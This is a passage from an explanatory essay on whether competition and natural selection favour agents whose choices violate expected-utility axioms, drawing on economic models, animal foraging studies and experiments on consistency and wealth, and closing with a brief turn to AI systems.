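Schipper's paper comes closest to our question, because his agents differ in whether they obey expected utility. They may be unsure what others will do, and they value each action by a formula with two parameters, δ for ignorance and α for optimism:

value = δ × [α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case] + (1 − δ) × expected payoff.

When δ is 0, the agent maximizes expected utility. When δ is 1, the agent ignores any evidence about what its rival is likely to do. It is then an extreme optimist if α is 1, and a maxmin agent that rules nothing out if α is 0.

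Suppose each firm in our market can produce anything from 0 to 6. A completely ignorant firm then produces 3 + 3α. At α = 1/3 it produces 4, the same as an ordinary firm playing against another ordinary firm. Schipper counts a firm as optimistic only if it is above such a benchmark. Only an output of 6, which requires extreme optimism, passes Schaffer's test.

Schipper proved a general version for games where each player's payoff depends on her own action and on a total of everyone's actions. In our market, the more one firm produces, the less the other gains from producing more, so their actions are what economists call strategic substitutes. In games with strategic substitutes, under some further conditions, there is a completely ignorant and optimistic type that is stable in Schaffer's sense. If one player's action instead makes the other's more worthwhile, the actions are strategic complements,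 and extreme pessimism can be stable.

One of Schipper's examples of complements is a joint project. Two partners each contribute between 0 and 1, and each receives a quarter of the square of their total contribution, minus half of her own contribution. If both contribute 1, each gains ½. If neither contributes, neither gains anything. If only one contributes 1, she loses ¼ and the other gains ¼. A pessimist assumes that her partner will contribute nothing, so she contributes nothing either. No partner can end up ahead of her, and one who contributes 1 ends up ½ behind.

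But two pessimists earn nothing from a project that would pay two trusting EU agents ½ each. If these pairs compete for growth, the pessimists lose. So pessimism has an advantage here only if selection depends solely on how each partner does relative to the other.

Schipper argues that his result holds even when types are hidden, because completely ignorant agents act the same way whatever they know about their opponents. This is right for selection within a small group. In our market, the optimist beats its rival by 18 to 9 when its type is visible and by 12 to 8 when it is hidden. In a large population of random pairs, whether types are visible still matters, and Schipper notes that his conclusions may not hold there.

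The result also doesn't favour incoherent agents over coherent ones with suitable goals. Schipper points out that in these games, his stable types behave just like agents who maximize their payoff relative to others. The two behave differently in another of his examples, where each partner contributes between 0.1 and 1 and receives the square of the total minus a tenth of her own contribution. Contributing 1 is best for her whatever her partner does, so agents who follow Schipper's formula contribute 1 however optimistic, pessimistic or ignorant they are. An EU agent who maximizes her relative payoff contributes 0.1. If her partner contributes 1, she earns 1.20 and her partner 1.11, though each would have earned 3.90 if both had contributed 1.

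### Could a coherent agent copy the gain?

An ordinary firm could also earn 18 if it could sign a public, binding contract to produce 6, and it would still be an EU agent that wanted only profit. In general, an EU agent that can bind itself before its rival chooses can adopt the decision rule of any other type. It can therefore match any gain that comes from the rival's response to what it is going to do.

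This doesn't necessarily remove the optimists. Suppose every ordinary firm can sign such contracts. When two of them meet and sign at the same moment, each commits to producing 4 and earns 16. When one meets an optimist, the optimist's nature has already committed it to producing 6 before the ordinary firm can sign, so the ordinary firm does best to commit to 3, which earns it 9. These profits are the same as in the first table, so optimists still make up 2/11 of the population.

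A coherent agent can also bind itself by hiring someone with different preferences. If an owner promises her manager a bonus for every sale, the manager will behave like the sales-minded firm. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem implies hiring such a delegate benefits the owner in almost every game they consider. The best delegate may even be incoherent. Schipper reports earlier work with Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey in which owners prefer an optimistic manager, whether firms compete by choosing quantities or prices, partly because optimists will accept lower pay. *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2009) lets rational players choose how optimistic to be before they play. It finds that pessimism can't be the dominant choice for both firms in a market where they choose quantities.

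Coherent agents with unusual goals need no contracts or managers, so we can compare them directly with incoherent agents. The table adds two visible types to our market. The sales-minded firm values each sale at an extra 3. The mild optimist puts one-third weight on the best case and two-thirds on its rival's actual output, r, so it produces 6 − r/3.

| Profit of | Against ordinary | Against extreme optimist | Against sales-minded | Against mild optimist |
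|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 9 | 9 | 12.96 |
| Extreme optimist | 18 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Sales-minded | 18 | 6.75 | 10 | 12.96 |
| Mild optimist | 17.28 | 8 | 10.08 | 13.5 |

The sales-minded firm does at least as well as the extreme optimist against every rival, and better against mild optimists. Unlike the extreme optimist, it can adjust its output, so two sales-minded firms avoid driving the price to zero. But the mild optimist beats them both in the long run. Once most firms are mild optimists, they earn about 13.5 and the other three types earn less. No firm can earn more than 13.5 against a mild optimist, because given how the mild optimist responds, its rival can do no better than produce 4.5.

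So a type that violates expected utility can take over a market from ordinary EU firms and from EU firms with a taste for sales. But an EU firm that maximises its profit plus a third of (its own output × its rival's output) will also produce 6 − r/3 and earn the same profit against every rival. As Shah pointed out, some utility function fits any behaviour, so an EU firm can also match any other rule for responding to a rival in a single game.

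The copy may not work in other games, though. The firm can apply the same mild optimism to quantities, prices or lottery tickets, whereas its double's odd taste for multiplied outputs applies only to this market. An EU agent that wanted to copy the optimist everywhere would need a new goal or a new contract in each situation. A contract also can't reproduce every gain. For example, a business partner may reward someone for being loyal by nature but offer nothing to someone who has merely promised to act loyally, even if both would act the same way.

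### Impostors

If looking like an optimist makes rivals produce less, a firm would do best to look like one while actually maximizing profit. Suppose an ordinary rival mistakes such an impostor for an optimist and produces 3. The impostor's best response is to produce 4.5, which earns it 20.25, compared with 18 for a real optimist. Samuelson concludes that selection would favour impostors whenever visible preferences differ from material payoffs, so a model needs to let both preferences and their signals evolve. He cites work by Robson showing that once both can evolve, "all bets are off".

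Impostors also reduce real optimists' profits. Suppose ordinary firms know what share of optimistic-looking firms are impostors. When the share reaches 40 percent, ordinary firms produce 3.33 against any firm that looks optimistic. Real optimists then earn 16 against ordinary firms, the same as an ordinary firm would. If nearly all optimistic-looking firms are impostors, ordinary firms go back to producing 4, and real optimists earn 12.

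The outcome depends on how hard it is for players to misrepresent their goals. Unusual goals also survive in another version of Heifetz and colleagues' market, where players can do so at a cost that rises with the square of the difference between the signaled goal and the true one. In 2004, Samuelson called modeling how preferences and signals evolve together an open problem. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) studies the case where deception evolves along with preferences.

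A public contract to behave aggressively has the same weakness. An owner who has announced a sales bonus of 3 can secretly cancel it, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. If her rivals suspect this, her announcement won't influence them. An optimistic firm that can't help producing 6 doesn't have this problem if its rivals can tell it apart from firms that are only pretending to be optimistic.

### When a few players sway the rest

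In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr argue that strategic incentives determine when a minority decides how a whole group behaves. If a minority gives the majority a reason to act as it does, a few selfish people can make cooperation collapse in a mostly cooperative group, and a few people who care about others can bring about cooperation in a mostly selfish one.

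The division of $10 shows how this can happen even when types are hidden. Suppose some responders refuse any offer below $4, and a selfish proposer can't tell who they are. Offering $4 leaves her with $6 for certain, while offering $1 leaves her with $9 only if the responder accepts. If more than a third of responders refuse offers below $4, then $4 is the better offer, and every selfish proposer will make it.

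However, the responders who would have taken $1 now get $4 as well, so the proud responders gain no advantage over them. If fewer than a third are proud, proposers offer $1, the proud refuse it, and selection works against them. Hidden pride can therefore persist once it is common, but it can't spread this way when it is rare.

In our two-firm market, the ordinary firm partly offsets the optimist's effect on total output. The optimist produces 2 more units than an ordinary firm would, but its rival produces 1 less, so total output rises by only 1. In the joint project, EU agents increase the effect of a pessimist, because an EU agent who expects her partner to contribute nothing also contributes nothing.

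A minority of pessimists can stop all contributions. Suppose contributing 1 costs 0.65 instead of 0.5, partners meet at random, and nobody can recognize a pessimist. EU agents who care about their own expected payoff and expect each other to contribute if it is worthwhile will contribute as long as fewer than one person in five is a pessimist. If one in ten is a pessimist, EU agents average 0.275 and pessimists 0.225, so pessimists become rarer. If more than one in five are pessimists, nobody contributes and everyone earns zero, so selection favors neither type.

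## When does consistency cost more than it saves?

In the examples so far, agents have mostly obeyed the axioms without using any resources, but real agents spend time, memory and computation on their decisions. Conlisk (1996) argued in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that economists should count deliberation as a cost like any other. Once we count it, an agent with an inconsistent rule that takes little deliberation may outgrow one with a consistent rule that takes much more.

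The collector with cyclic preferences loses 3 coins each time a dealer leads her round the cycle. Suppose this happens twice a year, and keeping her preferences in order would take time worth 10 coins a year. She does better to lose the 6 coins. If she could fix her preferences permanently for 10 coins, she would recover the cost within two years. In a long competition, then, recurring costs are the ones that matter, such as the time spent comparing each new option with all the old ones.

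Consistency alone can take little thought. For example, someone who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically will never have cyclic preferences. It's harder to be consistent while also pursuing a goal well. An agent that wants coherent probabilities for every combination of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions may have to keep track of more than a billion numbers. An agent that makes a fresh guess whenever a question comes up needs far less memory, but its guesses may contradict each other.

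### Optimizers and imitators

In 1980, Conlisk modelled a contest between optimizers, who put effort into finding the best action, and imitators, who copy other people with little effort. A simplified version of the model shows why neither type has to eliminate the other.

Suppose farmers choose a crop each year. The right crop earns 10 and any other earns nothing. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the right crop changes to one that nobody has been growing. An optimizer pays 2 to find out which crop is right, so he always ends up with 8. An imitator pays nothing and plants whatever a randomly chosen farmer planted last year.

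When 10 percent of farmers are optimizers, most of the crops an imitator might copy are out of date. He picks the right crop 47 percent of the time and earns 4.7 on average. When 90 percent are optimizers, he picks the right crop 89 percent of the time and earns 8.9, more than the optimizers earn. The advantage of optimizing shrinks as more farmers optimize, because imitators then have better examples to copy. The two types earn the same when 44 percent are optimizers, and the population settles there if the more successful type always spreads.

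The table shows where it settles for other costs and other rates of change.

| Cost of optimizing | 5% chance of change | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% optimizers | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 21% | 44% | 100% |
| 4 | 8% | 17% | 38% |

Imitators die out only when optimizing costs no more than the average loss from being one year out of date. That average loss is 1 when the chance of change is 10 percent.

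Sethi and Franke (1995), in *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, found a similar pattern in a model of a whole economy, where each producer gains more from expanding when others expand. Naive producers adjust their expectations based on past results, at no cost, while sophisticated producers pay for expectations that turn out to be right. Selection favours the sophisticated producers if optimizing costs little or the environment is highly variable, but the naive ones generally persist. A larger share of sophisticated producers goes with more variable output.

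Copying doesn't itself violate an axiom, but it can produce violations. A farmer might learn from one neighbour to prefer wheat to barley, from another to prefer barley to oats, and from a third to prefer oats to wheat. Each neighbour may be consistent, but the farmer now has cyclic preferences. He may still earn more than an optimizer if nobody exploits the cycle.

Selection can spread a rule that takes little thought, such as copying, without anyone calculating whether more thought would be worthwhile. An EU agent who accounted for the effort of thinking would arguably also choose to copy, but making that calculation would itself take effort.

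### Food that disappears

Some choices look inconsistent only because an observer has left something out. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can violate transitivity while maximizing the rate at which it gains food. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that this result requires that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

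Suppose an animal usually gains 1 unit of energy a minute, and occasionally comes across two of the foods below. Each food disappears after a certain time unless the animal has started eating it. The last column is the food's energy minus what the animal would have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to eat that food.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
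| A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 3 | 14 |

Given A and B, the animal should start with A, because B will still be there afterwards and the two together bring a net gain of 9. If it started with B, it would lose A. Given B and C, it should start with B and then eat C, for a net gain of 17. Given A and C, it can have only one, so it should take C. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

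Adding an option can also reverse the animal's choice between two others. Suppose food D is like C but lasts five minutes. When the animal finds A, C and D together, it should take A first and then D, for a net gain of 20, although it would choose C if only A and C were there.

The violation disappears once we describe the outcomes in full. The animal is choosing between meals, which it ranks consistently: B then C (17), C alone (14), A then B (9), A alone (6), B alone (3). *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* notes that the violations in McNamara and colleagues' model arise only when options may be unavailable later. If a dealer offered the animal single items with nothing to follow, it would rank C above A and A above B, so he couldn't money-pump it. This redescription is more convincing than adding regret to Allais's outcomes, because we can measure energy and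 time without looking at the animal's choices, and selection depends on both.

An animal's condition can mislead an observer in the same way. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that the value of an option depends partly on the chooser's state, so a bird hungrier in one test than another may reverse its choice without changing its goal. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, used models of state-dependent behaviour to study why animals' preferences between two options change when others become available.

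But the violation is real if the animal follows its habit where the habit doesn't fit. Suppose an experimenter removes the second food as soon as the animal chooses the first. An animal that still takes B over C loses 11 units. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, discuss the idea that some bad decisions are side effects of rules that perform well overall. If working out which foods will last uses half a unit of energy per choice, the habit is the better rule as long as it causes this loss in fewer than one choice in 22.

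### Doctors who jump to conclusions

An inconsistent rule can also save time. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, simulated doctors who learn from test results in different ways. Some follow Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities. They multiply each hypothesis's probability by how likely that hypothesis makes the new result, then rescale so that the total is 1. Others use a form of inference to the best explanation. Before rescaling, they add a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains all the results so far. These doctors' probabilities are coherent at any one moment, but their updating rule exposes them to a Dutch book made up of bets at different times.

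Each patient's condition depends on a hidden number, which can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and which is also the chance that any given test comes back positive. The doctors start by treating all eleven values as equally likely. After one positive test, a Bayesian doctor raises the probability of the value 1 from 9 to 18 percent, while a doctor who adds a bonus of 0.05 raises it to 26 percent.

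A doctor receives one test result per unit of time, up to a hundred, while her patient's risk of death rises. She intervenes as soon as she is more than 90 percent sure of one value. Intervening lowers the risk if she is right and raises it if she is wrong. Her score is the patient's chance of survival at that point.

Each simulation began with 50 Bayesian doctors, 50 who added a fixed bonus, and 100 split evenly between two rules that based the bonus on how strongly a hypothesis predicted the evidence. Bonus sizes were random at first. After every doctor had treated 100 patients, Douven removed the lower-scoring half and duplicated the rest. He repeated this for 100 generations and ran the simulation 100 times.

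The Bayesians consistently died out. Doctors with a fixed bonus were the most common type at the end, although in some runs they disappeared early because their initial bonuses averaged 0.125, which was far too large. The survivors' bonuses averaged 0.01, and 87.3 percent of their patients could expect to live, compared with 87.2 and 87.1 percent for the two other explanatory rules. When Douven changed how patients' risks rose over time, one of those two rules won, but the Bayesians still died out.

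The explanatory rules make doctors confident sooner, though they take slightly more computation than Bayes' rule, as Douven acknowledges. In separate simulations of coin tosses, a bonus of 0.05 usually brought an observer to 90 percent confidence in the truth faster than Bayes' rule did, but the observer's probabilities were slightly less accurate on average. The doctors were exposed to Dutch books but lost no money to them, because nobody was offering them bets.

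The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended Bayes' rule against Douven's work. He relies on a theorem that no other way of updating leads to better decisions on average, judged by the probabilities the agent starts with. The theorem assumes the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Pettigrew objects that Bayesians can't do this in one of Douven's games, where players have to raise a hand whenever they are more than 90 percent sure of a hypothesis. If a correct call earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, a Bayesian would want to raise her hand at anything above 50 percent. So we can't blame her way of updating if she loses when forced to wait for 90 percent.

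The same objection applies to the hospital. Suppose the right intervention halves a patient's risk of death and the wrong one moves it halfway to 100 percent. In the last unit of time, the patient's risk is 60 percent and a Bayesian doctor is 80 percent sure what is wrong. Under Douven's rules she does nothing, and the risk stays at 60 percent. If she intervened, her patient's risk would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80, or 40 percent.

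Douven's general reply to arguments of this kind is that they concern what an agent expects, while we care about what actually happens. But in his hospital the two coincide on average, because he draws the patients' hidden values with equal chances, as the doctors assume. A Bayesian who also knew how the patients' risks were generated, and who timed her interventions to maximize expected survival, would therefore do at least as well on average as any other doctor, but no such doctor took part. The bonus probably helped because it offset a threshold that was too strict for many patients.

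The result is still relevant. Douven chose a fixed threshold because studies of real physicians suggest that they use one, and working out the best moment to intervene takes a lot of calculation. An agent that can't do the calculation may do better by also departing from Bayes' rule, if that partly cancels the effect of the fixed threshold. But selection could achieve the same thing by lowering the threshold and leaving Bayes' rule alone. Douven let the size of the bonus evolve but gave the Bayesians nothing to adjust.

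Douven and Pettigrew also disagree about how to score accuracy. In other simulations, Douven found that the explanatory rule usually ended up slightly closer to the truth than Bayes' rule, but was much further away the rest of the time. Pettigrew compares it to a drug that gives two patients in three a little relief and makes the third far worse. Such a rule would do well if selection rewarded whoever was more accurate most often, and badly if a single large error could ruin an agent.

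### Traders who bid at random

In some markets, the rules of trade produce much of the gains that we might credit to careful traders. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in 1993 with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that name prices at random. The only restriction is that buyers never bid more than an item is worth to them and sellers never ask less than it costs them. In a double auction, where both sides name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer, these programs captured most of the possible gains from trade.

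Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer. In each round, the seller asks a random price between 40 and 100, and the buyer bids a random amount between 0 and 100. They trade the first time the bid is at least as high as the asking price, at the midpoint between the two. They will eventually trade, and their gains will add up to 60 whatever the price. Neither can lose money, because the seller never asks for less than 40 and the buyer never bids more than 100. We therefore can't infer from a market's efficiency that its traders are coherent.

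We also can't infer that incoherent traders earn as much as others, because efficiency depends on the total gain, while selection depends on each trader's share. Two random traders gain 30 each on average. Suppose instead that the seller always asks 90 and waits. She sells after about ten rounds, for 92.5 on average, and gains 52.5, leaving the buyer with 7.5. The total is still 60, so the market is just as efficient, but the seller grows much faster than a random one would.

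Like the optimistic firms in the previous section, she does well only while stubborn traders are rare. If she meets a buyer who never bids more than 50, they don't trade and neither gains anything.

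## Do more consistent people and animals do better?

If inconsistent choices waste money, consistent people should on average be richer than others with the same opportunities. Economists can test people for consistency without knowing what they want. Suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend on points in two accounts, and a coin flip decides which account pays her. At first, a point costs 1 token in account A and 2 tokens in account B, and she buys 20 points in A and 40 in B. Then the prices switch, and she buys 40 in A and 20 in B. Each time, the combination she bought at the other prices would have cost only 80 tokens. If she prefers more money to less, no fixed utility function explains both purchases.

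The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such reversals and longer cycles of the same kind. Someone who obeys it chooses as if she were maximizing some utility function. Afriat's efficiency index measures how much we would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove every violation. In this example, a 20 percent cut is enough, so the woman scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

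### Consistency and household wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave problems like these to a large sample of Dutch adults. People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

The 1,182 participants, drawn from a representative panel, each solved 25 problems and scored 0.881 on average. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, as did men and the young. In their 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who handled each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Their main estimate, which covers 517 households and adjusts for income, education, occupation, age and family structure, is a difference of 18 percent, or about €17,000 for a household with the median wealth of €93,000. If better decisions had produced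 the whole difference over thirty years, they would have added about half a percentage point a year to the growth of the household's wealth.

The estimate is imprecise. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms, the link was significant only at the 10 percent level. Using logarithms left out 74 households with negative wealth, and bad financial decisions may be most common among them.

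Intelligent people might be both more consistent and better at making money. Some of the subjects had taken a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Each additional right answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth, and adjusting for the test somewhat reduced the estimated effect of consistency. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.19, so they don't just measure the same thing. But three questions are a crude measure of intelligence, and Choi and colleagues had to assign an average score to people who hadn't taken the test, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the influence of intelligence.

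The link between consistency and wealth barely changed when Choi and colleagues adjusted for a household's past income, or for the person's conscientiousness, risk tolerance and expected lifespan.

None of these adjustments shows which way the causation runs. Wealth could make people more consistent by giving them time to think and experience with investing. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure young people's consistency and see who gets richer later.

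Consistency may have helped households choose better investments, which is a different advantage from avoiding money pumps. A household with a consistency score one standard deviation higher was 4.7 percentage points more likely to own its home, and it tended to keep slightly less of its wealth in checking and savings accounts. Buying a home with a mortgage was often a good financial decision because Dutch taxes strongly favour it.

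### What shoppers could lose

A dealer could exploit the woman with two accounts. He would buy 40 points in A and 20 in B for 80 tokens at the first set of prices, then sell them to her for 100 at the second. He would also buy the other combination for 80 at the second set of prices and sell it to her for 100 at the first. In total he would make 40 of the 200 tokens she spends, or 20 percent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed this percentage as a measure of inconsistency. They calculated it from the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern city over two years, divided into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP. A typical violation would have let a dealer take about 6 percent of what the household spent on food in the periods involved, or about $13 from a monthly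 food bill of $213.

The potential loss is even smaller as a share of two years' spending. Echenique and colleagues compared 325 pairs of periods for each household, and the median household had two pairs with a reversal. If a household had three such pairs and a dealer took 6 percent of its spending in each pair, it would lose about $77 of the roughly $5,500 it spent over the two years, or 1.4 percent.

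No such dealer existed, and the households bought their food at posted prices, so these figures show what someone could have taken from them, not what they lost. The woman with two accounts wasted tokens even without a dealer, because both combinations gave her the same chances of the same amounts. But a shopper who switches between coffee and cereal may have changed her mind.

Some of the violations may not be real, either. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less by using coupons. When they allowed for pricing errors about as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, none of the violations was large enough to rule out that the shoppers were consistent. They acknowledge that their test favours this conclusion.

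When Echenique and colleagues replaced the households' choices with random ones in a simulation, only three or four of the 494 households violated GARP. Random spending can look more consistent than real shopping, so a good consistency score doesn't prove that someone shops carefully.

As in the Dutch experiment, older, poorer and less educated households had more severe violations. Severity is hard to measure precisely. With 26 periods, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median of a household's potential losses are too hard to compute for large datasets. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) still defends the amount a dealer could take from someone as a useful measure of how far that person is from maximizing utility.

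### Consistent choices that violate expected utility

GARP is much less demanding than expected utility theory. As Choi and colleagues note, it requires a complete and transitive ranking of the options but not independence. They found that many of their subjects were especially drawn to putting equal amounts in both accounts, which guarantees the payoff. One explanation is Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion. A person who follows that theory violates independence but can still get a perfect score for consistency.

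Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested the same people against both standards. They asked American adults to bet on whether a simulated stock price would rise sharply, fall sharply or stay about the same. In each of 20 problems, subjects divided 100 tokens between two events, such as "rises sharply" and "doesn't rise sharply", at prices that varied from problem to problem. A subject counted as an EU agent if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function fitted all 20 answers. The table shows the results for the 501 subjects who used a desktop or laptop computer.

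| Standard | Share of subjects who met it |
|---|---|
| GARP | 44.3% |
| Expected utility | 1.8% |
| Maxmin | 2.0% |

Most subjects came close to obeying GARP. On average, shrinking their budgets by 3 percent was enough to remove the violations. They were much further from expected utility. The average subject's choices fit the theory only if we assume that her errors in judging relative prices differed between problems by a factor of up to 2.6. In a laboratory version with 127 students, a majority obeyed GARP, but nobody passed the expected-utility test when betting on stock prices. The test assumes that people dislike risk or are neutral towards it, so an expected-utility agent who enjoyed gambling would fail.

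Echenique, Imai and Saito also report from their earlier work that only five of more than 3,000 people in three online surveys made choices that fitted expected utility exactly when the odds were known. One of those surveys was the Dutch experiment, so almost all of its households, richer and poorer, violated expected utility, although an exact test also counts small mistakes as violations. The difference in their wealth may show that a stable ranking of options, or something associated with it, makes households richer, but it can't show that obeying independence does.

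Among the American subjects, those with household incomes between $50,000 and $150,000 were further from expected utility than those with less than $25,000. Subjects who did well on one of two tests of financial literacy were closer to it. Age, income, education and the other characteristics together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how far people were from expected utility. These results give no sign that people closer to expected utility prosper, though income isn't the same as wealth.

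Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, describe a 2011 experiment in which Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave 72 problems to more than 800 people. Subjects who violated expected utility and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after adjusting for attitude to risk, household income and success at school.

However, a cautious expected-utility agent gives up some average earnings for safety. The adjustment for attitude to risk should remove some of this effect, but only to the extent that the experimenters measured that attitude accurately.

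### Consistent beliefs and accurate ones

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied whether people's beliefs about a medical decision were consistent. They asked academics, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test, which screens men for prostate cancer. Suppose a man believes that one man in ten has prostate cancer, that the test detects nine cancers in ten, and that it gives a false alarm for one healthy man in ten. By Bayes' rule, he should then believe that half the men who test positive have cancer. If he says 90 percent, his beliefs are inconsistent.

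The researchers scored 125 people for consistency in this sense and for how closely their estimates matched the scientific evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the two scores were uncorrelated and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

Berg and colleagues found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to losses, and they suggest that consistency may matter little in decisions that reward accuracy. But the men's beliefs about the test didn't explain whether they had taken it. Inconsistent or inaccurate beliefs can't do much harm to people who don't act on them, so the study can't show how much inconsistency would harm people who do.

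Arkes and colleagues give an example of a false belief that people did act on. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS and failed to provide timely treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Yet someone who thinks there is a 99 percent chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does has coherent beliefs.

### Learning or elimination

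Arkes and colleagues also searched the literature for evidence that incoherence makes people worse off. In 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books, they found no one with cyclic preferences who kept losing money to a dealer. Another 200 publications dealt with people whose choice between two options changes when a third becomes available, and none showed that this left them worse off. In 2011, they asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples and received ten studies, only one of which seemed relevant. Its subjects placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to both happen than one of them was to happen at all. An earlier experiment had found a similar result with real money.

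This search is weaker evidence than it may seem, because very few of the studies had looked for costs. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have assumed the costs existed, or found none and not published the result. People can also lose money without going in a cycle, as the hidden fees discussed earlier show. Choi and colleagues cite a study of credit card users who made choices that clearly cost them money. Young and old users made such choices most often.

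Experiments on preference reversal come closest to a real money pump. In these experiments, people choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. In one well-known pair, the safer bet offers a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot offers an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average, so the inconsistency costs almost nothing by itself.

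A dealer can make money from someone who puts a higher price on one bet but would choose another. Suppose a woman prices a long shot at $5 and a safer bet at $3, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. The dealer sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $3, which leaves her with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

Arkes and colleagues reviewed the titles and abstracts of 1,036 articles on such reversals and found only four studies that measured what the reversals cost people. Chu and Chu (1990) let a dealer exploit their subjects, with a limit of two trades in some groups and no limit in another. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) repeated the exploitation over many rounds, and Cherry and Shogren ran a similar experiment in 2007.

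| Experiment | Reversals before exploitation | Reversals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit | 55 | 1, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | 33% of choices | Half as many after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not given | Only 2 of 54 people still reversed after three rounds |

In the fourth study (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), exploitation didn't make reversals rarer, but it cut their average cost by 39 percent.

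Experience reduces preference reversals less reliably when nobody exploits them. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of auctions, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds, even though subjects were playing for real money. In Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet. Braga and colleagues attribute this to a feature of their procedure.

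The people in these experiments became more consistent through learning, not selection. If a woman with $10,000 loses $2 to a dealer three times and then never makes the mistake again, she is $6 poorer, but her share of total wealth stops shrinking.

In a real market, learning and bankruptcy can produce the same figures. Suppose 46 of 100 traders are inconsistent at the start of a year, and 10 percent are inconsistent at the end. If all 100 are still trading, 36 of them must have learned. But the share would also fall to 10 percent if nobody learned and 40 of the inconsistent traders went broke, because 6 of the remaining 60 would be inconsistent. Researchers have to follow individual traders over time to tell the difference.

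Someone who has learned to price lottery tickets sensibly may still make inconsistent choices about loans or insurance, where she has had no practice. A trader who has gone broke, by contrast, no longer affects any market, but the inconsistency will persist if new traders arrive with it.

### Animals

Researchers have also tested animals for consistency. Echenique, Lee and Shum cite revealed-preference experiments with children, psychiatric patients and capuchin monkeys, and note that most such studies find few violations. These tests don't show whether consistency helps an animal. To find out, biologists would have to compare the lifespans or numbers of offspring of consistent and inconsistent animals.

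A low score might even be a sign of good adaptation. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal uses 1 unit of energy per period and gains 2 units whenever it finds food. It can store up to 40 units and dies if it runs out. The table compares three places where it might feed. The last column shows the chance that an animal with 15 units would starve before filling its reserves if it fed only there and no predator caught it.

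| Place | Chance of food per period | Chance of death by predator per period | Chance of starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None | 62.5% |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 14 million |

Suppose the animal has between 15 and 38 units. If it can choose between A and C, it should feed at A, where there are no predators, because it can recover quickly at C if its reserves run low. If it can choose between A and B, it should go to B straight away, because recovery there is too slow to leave until later. If it can choose between B and C, it should go to C, which offers more food at the same risk. It therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

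As with the disappearing food in the previous section, the cycle arises because the animal's best choice now depends on what will be available later. If it broke the cycle by feeding at C when A was available, it would meet more predators. If it instead broke it by feeding at A when the only alternative was B, it would be more likely to starve.

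## How strong is this pressure on AI systems?

A developer can change an AI system's way of choosing within days, while people and animals inherit theirs or learn them slowly. Most of the evidence so far concerns language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and are then trained to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by searching shops, sending messages or making payments.

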